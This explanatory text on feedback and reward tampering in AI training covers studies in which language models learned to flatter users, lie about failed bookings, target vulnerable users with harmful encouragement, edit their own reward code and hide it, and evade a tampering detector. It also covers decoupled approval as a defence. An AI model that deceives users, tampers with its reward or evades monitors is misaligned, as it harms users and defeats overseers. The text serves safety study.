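An agent that chooses actions to raise its rating can gain by changing the judge. Suppose an engineer rates the repair agent's patches. The agent could raise the rating that the training software eventually records by writing a better patch, which is what she wants, but also by persuading her to care less about quality or by editing the file that stores her ratings. If the agent only predicted the rating she would give today, it might still learn her blind spots, but it would gain nothing by creating new ones.

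Let $R(a; j)$ be the rating of action $a$ by a judge in state $j$. If the judge stays in state $j_0$, training favours the action with the highest $R(a; j_0)$. If the action changes the judge's state to $j(a)$, training instead favours the action with the highest $R(a; j(a))$. Even a judge that starts with no faults can then give the wrong feedback.

This also undermines the low-stakes argument, which depends on a bad decision receiving a low score and so becoming less likely. If the decision raises its own score, retraining makes it more likely, and more frequent retraining makes this happen faster.

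### Training on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a chatbot's users are its judges. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

Some of the model's learned behaviour exploited faults that were there from the start. Users asking about politics liked agreement, so the model learned to endorse even extreme opinions. Users booking a ticket couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

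In another setting, the model advised users who were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who did it had a good experience and could give higher ratings in the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. This is the study's clearest case of a decision that changes the judge, but Williams and colleagues consider the setup unrealistic.

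This kind of training can go wrong even when few users are vulnerable. In simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users were likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earns the highest reward, because the model can treat most users well and still exploit the rest. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

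The researchers tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so it could make a harmful model look safer. They also tried having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. In the therapy and politics tasks, the filter removed many of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that got through.

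Training also changed the models' written reasoning, although it had included none. When asked for its reasoning, the therapy model usually justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good, even if it had to misread the user's description to do so. The researchers couldn't tell whether this reasoning reflected how the model reached its answers.

The same harmful behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. But the users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to give flawed feedback. The study therefore shows what training on such feedback can do, but it doesn't measure how many real users would give it. The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is better evidence about real users, though OpenAI didn't report that the model had targeted vulnerable people.

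### Models that edit their own reward

A system with access to its training code may be able to alter the process that assigns its reward without influencing anyone. Altering that process is called reward tampering. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), a summary of research by Denison and colleagues, describes a test of whether milder cheating can lead to reward tampering.

The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour. The first rewarded it for echoing a user's political views, and a later one for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave the model access to a version of its own code, including the part that set its reward, but never trained it in that setting.

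The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and hid the tampering in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Training the model to be harmless didn't significantly change the rate. Training away the sycophancy reduced the rate substantially, but not to zero.

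At a tampering rate of 0.14%, about 75% of batches of 1,000 episodes would contain at least one case. If training had reinforced those cases, tampering could have spread very quickly, because a model that sets its own reward can make it as large as it likes. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 1 and a tampering model gives itself 100. Under the update rule used earlier for sham patches, a single update would multiply the odds of tampering by $e^{9.9}$, or about 20,000, and make it the usual choice. Tampering would spread more slowly under GRPO, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of attempts.

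The experiment was artificial. The researchers told the model that it was in training, gave it a private place to plan and deliberately rewarded dishonesty beforehand. Anthropic made no claim about how models of the time would behave in realistic use. The rare tampering seen in 2024 is also weak evidence of how more capable systems will behave. The model that Anthropic trained on hackable environments in 2026 also tampered with its reward function in simulations.

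### Judging one action and taking another

Developers can try to catch and punish tampering, or they can change the learning rule so that it doesn't reward tampering. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) take the second approach in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. They build on Christiano's approval-directed agents, so the overseer rates each action for its overall merit, including its later consequences.

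Normally an agent takes an action and then receives feedback on it, so an action that corrupts the feedback can raise its own score. To prevent this, the overseer could judge every action before the agent takes it, but the agent would have to wait each time. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer about the other. The update then changes only the probability of the action the agent asked about.

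Suppose the overseer gives an approval of 1 to honest work and 0 to pressing a certain button. Pressing the button adds 10 to the next score the system records.

| Action the agent takes | Recorded score if it asks about work | Recorded score if it asks about the button |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 1 | 0 |
| Presses the button | 11 | 10 |

Ordinary training scores the action the agent takes. Working scores 1 and pressing the button scores 10, so the agent learns to press the button. Decoupled approval scores an action chosen independently of the one the agent takes. Whichever action the agent takes, work scores 1 point higher than pressing the button, so the agent learns to work.

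The mathematics is the same as for a baseline. Let $\delta(k)$ be the overseer's true approval of the action $k$ that the agent asks about, and $c$ the corruption caused by the action it takes. The average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k)\big].$$

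The last factor is zero, because raising some probabilities must lower others by the same total. The split into two terms is valid because the agent draws its two actions independently. Corruption still makes individual updates noisier, but on average it doesn't change their direction.

### Pushing blocks to change the score

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the agent's feedback, so the agent can change its feedback by moving the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

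| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
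| Feedback the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows that agents sometimes disturb the blocks even when they gain nothing by it, so 6% is a realistic target. Most of the improvement came from approval alone. An agent that doesn't plan for later rewards has no reason to seek out the blocks. The agents trained on approval of their own actions tampered only when they came across blocks on the way to the apples. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering in the policy-gradient version.

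Before the researchers used the detector in training, it caught all the tampering by a separate agent that tampered in the usual way. The agent trained against it eventually learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Ward and colleagues found the same weakness in language models six years later, when a penalty on one form of cheating led to another. Decoupled approval doesn't depend on recognising tampering, and the overseer in these experiments did not try to penalise it.

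The results come from two runs of each method, except for ordinary reinforcement learning, which had three runs and a tampering rate that varied by 20% across them. The overseer was a neural network trained with access to the true rewards, and training took about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. A human overseer would also find it harder to judge actions the agent never takes, because she would have to imagine their consequences.

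### Where decoupling fails

The proof assumes that tampering changes every score by the same amount, whatever the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real situations. The assumption fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the score only for questions about themselves. Suppose pressing the button persuades the overseer that pressing buttons is worth 10, but leaves her opinion of work at 1. If the agent presses the button with probability $p$, work scores 1 on average and the button scores $10p$. Training then favours the button if $p$ is above 0.1 and work if it is below. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the method might still be safe if such actions are rare enough.

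Persuasion often works this way. A chatbot that convinces someone that smoking is harmless raises that person's opinion of its advice to smoke, but not of all the other advice it might have given. Decoupled approval therefore offers the least protection against some of the behaviour that worried Williams and colleagues. It also gives an agent no reason to protect its feedback. An agent that accidentally replaced every future score with the same number would have nothing left to learn from, and the damage might be permanent.

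Separating the judgement from the action doesn't help if the judgement still depends on corruptible outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues describe a failed variant of MONA, which took its approval from a frozen copy of the model, as related to decoupled approval. The frozen copy removed any reason for the model to coordinate with its future self, but reward hacking still returned. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes choosing how far approval should depend on outcomes as an open problem.

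Uesato and colleagues recommend combining decoupling with detection, so that undetected tampering at least earns nothing. They also point out that developers can use a detector to decide whether to release a system. This is safer if the detector played no part in training, because training could not have rewarded the system for evading it. That protection weakens if developers keep retraining until a version passes.
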